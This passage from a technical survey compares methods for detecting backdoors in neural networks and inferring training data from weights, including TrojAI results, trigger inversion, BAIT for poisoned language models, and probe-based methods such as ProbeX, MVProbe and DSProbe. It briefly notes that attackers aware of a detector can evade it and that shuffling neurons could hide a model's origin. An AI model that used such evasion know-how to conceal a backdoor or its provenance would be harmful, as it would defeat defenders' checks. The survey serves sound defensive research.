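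The detector DFBScanner computes up to 62 indicators for each class from the network's final layer, including the mean, variance and norm of the class's weights, its bias, and how much its weights differ from those of other classes. It averages these indicators into one score per class and compares the list of scores with the average list for clean networks. If the two lists are not similar enough, it reports a backdoor and names the class with the highest score as the target.

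Yu and colleagues compared detectors on 1,200 poisoned and 210 clean image classifiers, covering ten kinds of attack and twelve architectures. FreeEagle, MM-BD and BARBIE start from random inputs and optimise them separately for each network.

| Detector | What it uses | Backdoors found | Clean networks flagged | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-test of Fields and colleagues | Final-layer weights | 64.1% | 11.4% | 0.2 ms |
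| DFBScanner | Final-layer weights and biases | 97.2% | 0.95% | 1 ms |
| FreeEagle | Optimised inputs | 37.9% | 12.4% | 10 minutes |
| MM-BD | Optimised inputs | 38.7% | 21.4% | 8 minutes |
| BARBIE | Optimised inputs | 87.9% | 59.0% | 1.7 hours |

On the full set of 4,320 poisoned and 382 clean networks, DFBScanner still found 97.2% of the backdoors, but it also flagged 4.2% of the clean networks. For one small convolutional design trained on CIFAR-10, it found only 66% of the backdoors.

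DFBScanner had an advantage in this test because Yu and colleagues chose its indicators and thresholds for each architecture and dataset, using 1,024 other networks with the same kinds of attack. However, they also tuned the competing detectors, and DFBScanner did almost as well when tuned on only a random half of the attacks. In a separate test without labelled networks, they used DFBScanner to look for outliers in mostly clean collections. With three poisoned networks per architecture and dataset, it found 51 of the 54 and flagged no clean ones.

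These results favour reading the weights, but they say little about litmus patterns, which Yu and colleagues did not test.

### The TrojAI programme

TrojAI provides the broadest comparison. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began the programme in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. In each round, research teams received models labelled as clean or poisoned and built detectors. The standards institute NIST then ran the detectors on hidden test models.

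The main alternative to weight-reading in these rounds was trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It typically uses gradients to adjust a patch on ordinary images until the model assigns them to another class. If a small patch changes the class of nearly all the images, the model probably has a backdoor. Unlike input-probing with fixed probes, trigger inversion starts a new search for every model, and it usually needs the weights to compute the gradients.

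The table compares the best AUCs that Reese and colleagues list for methods that only read weights and for methods that run the model. Some methods in the second group measure how sensitive a model is to its inputs instead of reconstructing a trigger.

| Round | Reading weights | Running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
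| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| PDF malware, December 2022 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Navigation agents, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Malware, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Neither approach is better in every case, but methods that run the model win by larger margins. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme, especially for the larger models of the later rounds. It also takes far more computation than reading the weights. Earlier trigger-inversion tools needed about 50 hours to scan one object detector, although a method developed for TrojAI cut this to a few hundred seconds. One method that reads weights processed all the test models in the PDF malware round in about ten minutes.

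That weight-reader uses simple statistics of the weights, much like StatNN, and scored 0.99. Another team applied a network with built-in permutation symmetry, similar to a metanetwork, to the raw weights of the same round's models and scored only 0.80. The statistics may have suited these models better, but the result shows that a more sophisticated weight-reader is not necessarily better at detecting backdoors.

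### When reading the weights works

The 0.99 on traffic signs comes from an even simpler method. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) selects the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from poisoned models and trains a logistic regression on them. Most of the models in the paper's TrojAI rounds started from a common pretrained model, so the method first subtracts that model's weights, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning.

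The common starting point also keeps the neurons in roughly the same order. Models trained from random weights have no shared order, so permutation symmetry makes the method less accurate on them. On one set of MNIST classifiers trained from scratch, its AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Sorting the values within each weight matrix, which makes their original order irrelevant, raised the AUC to 0.87. But on the fine-tuned ResNets of the traffic-sign round, sorting lowered it from 1.00 to 0.80 because it discarded useful information about position.

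The method generally needs about 50 training models of the same architecture, and they have to resemble the models under test. In the object detection round of February 2023, the training and test models had different distributions and triggers, and Huster and colleagues' method scored only 0.52. Trigger inversion reached 0.93, presumably because it searches each model directly and so depends less on the backdoors in the training set. A change of trigger did less harm in a smaller experiment on Fashion-MNIST classifiers, where the method learned from one type of trigger, was tested on another, and with sorting still scored between 0.83 and 1.00.

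Huster and colleagues found that backdoors in question-answering models were harder to detect in RoBERTa than in two less complex models. They suggest that a model with more capacity than its task requires may be able to store a backdoor without obvious changes to its weights. If so, backdoors in large models would be harder to detect from the weights even when there is enough memory to process them.

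### Language models

The results of TrojAI's April 2024 language-model round favoured running the model. Reese and colleagues list two methods with an AUC of 1.00 and no result for a method that reads weights. One of the two, BAIT, searches for the attacker's chosen response instead of the trigger. It adds each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary to the end of a set of ordinary prompts and checks what the model writes next. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, but a poisoned model given the first word of the attacker's sentence tends to complete that sentence whatever the prompt was.

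Like litmus patterns, BAIT therefore finds a backdoor without using the trigger. It needs only output probabilities, and its developers also tried it on three closed OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned. Its average AUC across 125 models was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that search for the trigger and the response together.

These tests covered backdoors that produce a fixed sentence. Reese and colleagues still consider the problem unsolved for large language models, because a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

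### False alarms and deliberate evasion

When backdoors are rare, even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise many more false alarms than there are backdoors. DFBScanner flagged 4.2% of clean models on its full benchmark. At that rate, if one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector would raise about 42 false alarms for every real backdoor.

Trigger inversion can raise false alarms because clean models can learn shortcuts that work like triggers. A patch optimised against a clean object detector can succeed more than half the time. Ex-Ray, a TrojAI method, treats a suspected trigger as harmless if it merely reproduces the natural differences between two classes. This check improved the accuracy of one existing scanner by 17 to 41%.

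All these error rates also assume that the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector. Kolouri et al., Fields et al. and Yu et al. each found that an attacker who knows how their detector works can evade it, though Fields et al. and Yu et al. found that evading it made the poisoned models less accurate.

Reese and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by screening many models quickly from their weights and then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. Trigger inversion also provides better evidence, because it produces a candidate trigger that anyone with access to the model can test, whereas a weight-reader gives only a probability that a backdoor exists.

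## Probes that look inside the network

Researchers have combined weight-reading and input-probing in two ways. Some methods run the target network on real inputs and record the activations of its hidden neurons along with its outputs. Others, designed for large models, multiply one of the target's weight matrices by learned vectors without running the network.

### Adding responses to the graph

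Kofinas and colleagues built the first kind of combination into their graph metanetwork, Neural Graphs. They learn a set of probes, run the target network on each one and record the value of every neuron. They add each neuron's values, which they call probe features, to its node in the graph alongside its bias, while the edges still hold the weights.

In the example from the first section, the network computes 4·max(0, 2x − 1) + 5·max(0, −x + 3) + 1. For the probes 1 and 4, its nodes receive these features:

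| Node | Value at x = 1 | Value at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 4 |
| First hidden neuron | 1 | 7 |
| Second hidden neuron | 2 | 0 |
| Output | 15 | 29 |

If the hidden neurons swap places, their rows swap and the other rows stay the same. The metanetwork no longer has to simulate a forward pass for these inputs, but it still has to store features for every weight.

### HiddenProbe

HiddenProbe, the method of Sarangi and colleagues, keeps the hidden activations but drops the weights. It describes each hidden neuron by its values for the N probes:

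v = (x(p₁), x(p₂), …, x(p_N))

The hidden layer of the example becomes the set {(1, 7), (2, 0)}. HiddenProbe combines the neurons' lists with a Set Transformer, an attention-based network that compares the lists with one another first and gives the same result whatever their order. Adding up the lists would also ignore order, but it would lose information, because the set {(1, 0), (2, 7)} has the same sum, (3, 7). The Set Transformer step gives one vector for each hidden layer. HiddenProbe joins these vectors in layer order, appends the final outputs for all the probes, and passes everything to an ordinary network that makes the prediction. Training adjusts the probes, the Set Transformers and the final network together.

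Reordering neurons is easier to handle in activations than in weights. Suppose a network has two hidden layers, A and B, and W is the weight matrix between them. Reordering the neurons of A rearranges the columns of W, and reordering those of B rearranges its rows, so W becomes P_B W P_Aᵀ, where P_A and P_B are the permutation matrices for the two reorderings. A metanetwork has to account for both changes, each of which also affects a neighbouring matrix. The activations of A are rearranged only when the neurons of A are reordered, and the same is true of B. HiddenProbe can therefore process each layer separately, with a standard method for sets.

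A drawback of recording the hidden neurons is that some symmetries of the weights can now affect HiddenProbe. If we rescale the first neuron by a factor of 10, its values change from (1, 7) to (10, 70), while the outputs stay at 15 and 29. A predictor that receives only the outputs must give the same answer as before, but HiddenProbe might not. HiddenProbe also needs access to the inside of the model, so it can't be used on models behind an API.

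The transformer version avoids most of the symmetries of attention because it records each block's output rather than the queries, keys and values inside it. Its probes are sequences of different lengths. Sarangi and colleagues vary the length because their theory uses one-token sequences to determine the value weights and longer ones to determine how a head divides its attention.

HiddenProbe matched or outperformed ProbeGen with about half as many probes in a comparison of the two methods at 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 probes. The comparison used a single random seed, so small differences are weak evidence. Halving the number of probes halves the number of forward passes, but HiddenProbe gets more data from each pass.

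### Why large models need another method

HiddenProbe and ProbeGen both learn their probes by backpropagating through whole target networks. Kahana and colleagues acknowledged that models the size of Stable Diffusion would need another solution.

Graph metanetworks are not a practical alternative for models of this size. In *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, Eliahu Horwitz and colleagues describe an attempt to apply Neural Graphs to a single layer of a vision transformer. The method fit on a 24 GB GPU only with a small internal dimension, and its predictions were close to random.

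A simpler option is to flatten the weights of one layer and train a linear classifier on them, but even this classifier can be large. For a 768 × 768 matrix and 100 yes-or-no labels, it needs about 59 million coefficients. For a layer of Stable Diffusion and the largest set of classes tested, it had 1.4 billion, about twice the number of parameters in Stable Diffusion itself. The classifier also depends on the order of the neurons, which usually makes this approach fail, though it can work if all the target models have a common ancestor.

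### Model Trees

A Model Tree consists of one pretrained model and all the models fine-tuned from it, directly or through other fine-tuned models. For example, all descendants of the language model Llama 3 belong to one tree. Two models with the same architecture belong to different trees if their ancestors started from different random weights.

Horwitz and colleagues tested how much a common ancestor matters with two groups of 500 small residual networks. They trained each network to recognise 25 classes, drawn at random from a list of 50. The networks in one group all started from the same weights, which came from training for a single pass through images of 25 other classes. Those in the other group each started from their own random weights. A linear classifier then predicted from a network's weights whether each of the 50 classes was in its training data. The predictions were right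 84.4% of the time for the first group and 50.2% for the second, compared with 50% for guessing.

Adding networks from other trees to the training data made the predictions worse. With 350 networks from one tree, the classifier reached 84.4% on that tree. Adding the same number from a second tree lowered this to 75.2%, and with four trees it was 72.4%.

The likely reason is that a neuron mostly keeps its position and role during fine-tuning, so the same entry of a weight matrix has much the same function in every model of a tree. Huster and colleagues also relied on this when they looked for backdoors in the TrojAI models.

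How useful this is depends on how many public models belong to large trees. Horwitz and colleagues analysed about 250,000 models on Hugging Face whose pages name the model they came from. Half of these models belonged to the 20 largest trees, and more than 70% belonged to the 196 trees with at least 100 members. But Hugging Face hosted about 800,000 models at the time, and the analysis could not include those that do not name an ancestor, which are the models for which a predictor would be most useful.

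### The Model Jungle benchmark

Horwitz and colleagues also built a benchmark of 14,000 fine-tuned models, called Model Jungle. It has two parts:

| | Image classifiers | Stable Diffusion adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Ancestors | A ResNet with 101 layers and three vision transformers | Stable Diffusion, versions 1.2 to 1.5 |
| Training data of each model | 50 random classes out of the 100 in CIFAR-100 | 5 to 10 images of one ImageNet class |
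| What the learner predicts | Which 50 classes | Which class |

The three vision transformers have the same architecture, but one was pretrained on labelled images and the other two, MAE and DINO, on unlabelled ones. Each of the four ancestors has 1,000 descendants, trained with randomly chosen settings such as the learning rate.

An adapter is a small add-on that changes a large model without retraining all of it. The adapters here use LoRA, which keeps the original weight matrix fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices to it. For a 1,280 × 1,280 matrix, B and A together have about 41,000 entries, compared with 1.6 million in the full matrix. One set of 5,000 adapters has 25 for each of 200 classes, and the other has five for each of 1,000 classes.

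### ProbeX

Horwitz and colleagues' own method, ProbeX, is a much smaller predictor for a single layer. It multiplies the layer's weight matrix W by learned vectors u₁, …, u_r, which form the columns of a matrix U. With 128 vectors, the product WU reduces a 768 × 768 matrix from 589,824 numbers to 98,304. ProbeX then computes

ŷ = T · Σₗ Mₗ · ReLU(VᵀWuₗ)

The same matrix V shortens every product Wuₗ, a separate matrix Mₗ processes each shortened product, and T turns the sum of the results into predictions. Training sets these matrices and the vectors uₗ together. The predictor has 2.3 million parameters, about 1/25 as many as the linear classifier for a vision transformer, and trains in under ten minutes on one small GPU.

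ProbeX was also more accurate. It got 71% to 89% of the labels right on the four groups of image classifiers, while the linear classifier got 61% to 71%. With only 700 training models per ancestor, a linear classifier with 59 million coefficients can easily overfit.

### Is this querying or reading?

ProbeX is better described as a compressed reading of the weights than as input-probing, although it sends vectors through part of the network and classifies the results. Horwitz and colleagues' Proposition 1 helps to show why. If there are enough vectors and all later steps are linear, this kind of predictor can represent exactly the same functions as a linear classifier that reads every weight.

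The proof uses one vector for each input of the layer, with a 1 in that input's position and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying W by (1, 0, …, 0) returns its first column, multiplying by (0, 1, 0, …, 0) returns the second, and so on. These vectors are the columns of U, so U is the identity matrix and WU equals W. Harb and colleagues had used the same equivalence for linear policies.

Horwitz and colleagues call their method "a blend of both approaches", since a weight matrix also defines a function. This is true of the layer alone, because Wu is its output for u before the bias and activation are applied. But u is not an input to the network. The earlier layers might never produce such a vector, and the prediction doesn't use the later layers.

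ProbeX also lacks input-probing's main advantage, which is that symmetries of the weights don't matter. Take the matrix

W = [1 2; 3 4]

where the semicolon separates the rows, and the vector u = (1, 0). The product Wu is (1, 3). If two neurons in the previous layer swap places, the columns of W swap too, and the product becomes (2, 4), although the network as a whole still computes the same function. Reordering the layer's own neurons can also change the prediction, because V has separate coefficients for each of them. ProbeX works despite this because models in the same tree normally keep the same order.

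### What the products leave out

In May 2026, *What Linear Probes Miss* raised another objection to ProbeX. If Z is a matrix with ZU = 0, then

(W + Z)U = WU + ZU = WU

so W and W + Z give identical products, however much they differ. Such matrices exist whenever there are fewer vectors than the layer has inputs. With 128 vectors and 768 inputs, the products determine only 128 combinations of the 768 weights in each row. The remaining 640 dimensions can change without any effect on WU.

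Suppose W is the matrix above and the only vector is u = (1, 1). Then Wu = (3, 7). The matrix

Z = [1 −1; 2 −2]

satisfies Zu = 0, so W + Z = [2 1; 5 2] also gives (3, 7), although all four of its weights differ from those of W.

Heo, Seo and Yoo therefore add three more products in their method, MVProbe. One uses the transposed matrix Wᵀ, which summarises the columns instead of the rows. The other two use WWᵀ and WᵀW, known as Gram matrices. Each entry of WWᵀ is the dot product of two rows of W, so it measures how similar the incoming weights of two neurons are. WᵀW does the same for the columns. In the example, with v = (1, 0) as the vector for the products that start from the output side, the four views are:

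| View | Product | Result for W | Result for W + Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows | Wu | (3, 7) | (3, 7) |
| Columns | Wᵀv | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Similarity of rows | WWᵀv | (5, 11) | (5, 12) |
| Similarity of columns | WᵀWu | (24, 34) | (41, 17) |

The last view distinguishes the matrices even though it uses the same u as the first. MVProbe computes Wu and then Wᵀ(Wu) rather than the full Gram matrix, so a Gram view takes only about twice as many operations as a simple one. Gram views and simple views give results on different scales, because Gram views multiply weights by weights. MVProbe therefore shifts and rescales each view's results to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points across all layers.

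The objection is correct, but it does not fully explain why MVProbe does better. In Heo, Seo and Yoo's ResNet experiments, the layer had 256 inputs, so the 512 vectors in a larger version of ProbeX would normally determine its matrix completely. That version still scored only 87.2%, compared with 92.2% for MVProbe. If the extra views help, it must therefore be by putting the information in a more usable form.

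Changes other than the extra views also contribute to MVProbe's improvement over ProbeX. On the ResNets, with 128 vectors for each method, ProbeX scored 81.6%, while MVProbe restricted to the first view, the one ProbeX uses, scored 90.4%. Most of the improvement there must come from differences such as the rescaling. The extra views contributed more on the DINO models, where ProbeX scored 72.5%, MVProbe with only the first view scored 74.2%, and MVProbe with all four views scored 78.3%.

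*The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that longer products such as WWᵀWu can separate matrices that shorter products cannot. The paper also tests adding third- and fourth-order views to MVProbe, using a control with equally many additional views but none of higher order. With the higher-order views, MVProbe scored 93.5% on the ResNets, compared with 92.2% for the control, but it scored 0.4 to 1.7 points below the control on the three groups of vision transformers. Adding only third-order views did not bring a consistent gain over their own control either. If the main benefit were the ability to distinguish more matrices, the longer products should have helped further.

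### Subtracting the common ancestor

Shin and colleagues published their own method, displacement probing (DSProbe), in November 2026. It starts from the fact that fine-tuned models closely resemble their ancestor. In the layers they used, the difference between the average of the fine-tuned weight matrices and the ancestor's matrix ranged from 1.6% of the ancestor matrix's norm for the ResNets to 4.0% for the DINO models. Most of what ProbeX and MVProbe read is therefore the same for every model in the tree and carries no information about an individual model's training data.

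DSProbe subtracts the ancestor's matrix W₀ before multiplying. Suppose W₀ is the matrix [1 2; 3 4] from the earlier examples and fine-tuning adds 0.1 to the top left entry in one model and to the bottom left entry in another. With u = (1, 1), the results are:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wu | (3.1, 7) | (3, 7.1) |
| (W − W₀)u | (0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1) |

The vectors in the first row point in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.999, while those in the second row are at right angles to each other. DSProbe does the same for the Gram views, replacing WᵀW with the difference WᵀW − W₀ᵀW₀.

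Shin and colleagues also use these differences to explain why Gram views are useful when higher orders are not. Under plain gradient descent with a small learning rate, each training step changes WᵀW by an amount that depends mainly on the layer's inputs and on how changing those inputs would reduce the error. The total change should then reflect which features the layer learned during fine-tuning. They say it is an open question whether this holds for long training or for optimizers that adapt the learning rate.

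Subtracting W₀ adds no information, because (W − W₀)u = Wu − W₀u and W₀u is the same for every model. A predictor could in principle learn this constant shift by itself. Shin and colleagues tested this on the ResNets by giving MVProbe a trainable constant for each view. When the constants started at zero, accuracy was 91.1%, the same as without them. When they started at the values equivalent to subtracting the average model, accuracy was 96.7%. Training evidently could not find the better solution from zero, even though the predictor could represent it. Subtracting a random matrix with the same norm as W₀ did not help either (91.2%).

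Their second version, R-DSProbe, does not need the ancestor. It learns which matrix to subtract, starting from the average of the tree's training models and adjusting it along with the rest of the predictor. The table gives the percentage of correct labels on the image classifiers, averaged over five runs. Shin and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, so the scores for ProbeX and MVProbe differ somewhat from the earlier ones. They gave ProbeX 512 vectors to match the other methods, which use four views of 128 each.

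| Target models | StatNN | ProbeX, 512 vectors | MVProbe | DSProbe | R-DSProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 65.83 | 89.89 | 91.09 | 96.82 | 97.33 |
| Supervised transformer | 52.43 | 89.17 | 92.41 | 95.93 | 96.51 |
| MAE | 50.54 | 77.02 | 81.24 | 83.84 | 85.24 |
| DINO | 50.53 | 69.87 | 77.88 | 77.89 | 79.11 |

StatNN uses statistics from every layer but is barely better than guessing on the transformers. On the ResNets, R-DSProbe gets fewer than three of a model's 100 labels wrong, compared with about nine for MVProbe. On the DINO models, R-DSProbe gets 21 wrong. Subtracting the ancestor made no difference there, and only the learned matrix brought a small gain, so the common ancestor cannot be the main obstacle for every kind of model.

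R-DSProbe also needs fewer vectors than MVProbe. When MVProbe used 128 vectors per view, R-DSProbe matched it with 6 on the ResNets, 24 on the supervised transformers, 32 on the MAE models and 96 on the DINO models.

### Results on Stable Diffusion adapters

For the adapters, the methods turn the product BA for one layer into a vector and predict the class whose name has the closest CLIP vector. They can therefore recognise classes that do not occur among the training adapters. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions in Shin and colleagues' experiments, alongside the chance of a correct guess.

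| Adapters | Guessing | ProbeX, 512 vectors | MVProbe | R-DSProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-class set, known classes | 0.6 | 97.92 | 99.80 | 99.84 |
| 200-class set, new classes | 3.3 | 93.25 | 95.25 | 95.53 |
| 1,000-class set, known classes | 0.1 | 32.22 | 98.00 | 99.04 |
| 1,000-class set, new classes | 0.7 | 52.77 | 97.09 | 98.48 |

There are fewer new classes than known ones (30 against 170 in the smaller set and 150 against 850 in the larger), which makes the new ones easier to guess. They are also not entirely new, because the researchers used validation adapters from largely the same classes to choose which version of the trained predictor to test.

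ProbeX does well with 25 adapters per class but fails with five, while MVProbe does well with both. MVProbe's advantage seems to come from the Gram views. Heo, Seo and Yoo tested layers where ProbeX classifies at most about a quarter of the adapters correctly. Using the row and column views together did no better, but using all four views, including the Gram views, raised accuracy to between 62% and 90%.

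On these layers, representations based on the Gram matrix WWᵀ separated pairs of adapters for the same class from pairs for different classes almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.99 for known classes, while those based on WᵀW were no better than chance. This may be because LoRA training normally starts with a random A and a zero B. If every adapter has its own random A, the randomness largely averages out in WWᵀ = B(AAᵀ)Bᵀ, because the rows of a large random matrix are nearly perpendicular. It does not average out in WᵀW = Aᵀ(BᵀB)A, where A is on the outside of the product.

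Subtracting the ancestor is unnecessary for adapters, because BA is already the difference from it. DSProbe is therefore the same as MVProbe here, and R-DSProbe only adds the learned matrix. R-DSProbe's gain of 1.0 to 1.4 points on the larger set is statistically significant, but the gains on the smaller set could be due to chance.

### Outside a known Model Tree

All these scores are for models that share an ancestor with the training models. Horwitz and colleagues state that ProbeX cannot process a new tree without further training, and Model Jungle includes no test of whether any method could. For each new ancestor, someone would have to collect or train labelled descendants. For image classifiers, Model Jungle includes 700 training models per ancestor.

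Assigning a model to one of the known trees is easy, at least on this benchmark. Shin and colleagues grouped the 2,988 vision transformers into three clusters by the distances between their weights, and the clusters matched the three trees exactly. Errors in this step would hurt the predictor. R-DSProbe's accuracy fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points when they replaced 5% of a tree's training models with the closest models from other trees, and by 3.6 to 5.3 points when they replaced 10%.

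They also trained a predictor in which all four trees share most of the parameters, but each has its own vectors and its own matrix to subtract. Sharing reduced the total from 139 million parameters to 39 million and lowered R-DSProbe's average accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.8 points for MVProbe. Subtracting a matrix for each tree evidently makes models with different ancestors somewhat more comparable, though the predictor had still trained on all four trees.

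Model Jungle contains no language models, which Shin and colleagues consider the most promising next application because they have many fine-tuned versions and much larger weight matrices. The benchmark also tests only one kind of property, the classes in a model's training data. These classes may be easier to detect in a single layer than a model's accuracy or a backdoor.

The published comparisons also don't show how well querying the whole model would work. *What Linear Probes Miss* reports 78.3% for ProbeGen on the ResNets and 61.3% on the DINO models, but its discussion suggests that this version was adapted to a single layer. Shin and colleagues left ProbeGen out because it runs the whole model. A simple baseline for an image classifier would be to show it photographs of each of the 100 classes and look at its outputs, much as ProbeLog does. For an adapter, one could generate a few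 pictures and see what they contain.

Another useful test would be to shuffle a model's hidden neurons, which someone could do to hide where the model came from without changing anything it does. Shuffling could move the model's weights far from the rest of its tree and move the entries of W out of the positions that ProbeX and its successors rely on. HiddenProbe and ProbeGen, however, would make the same prediction as before.
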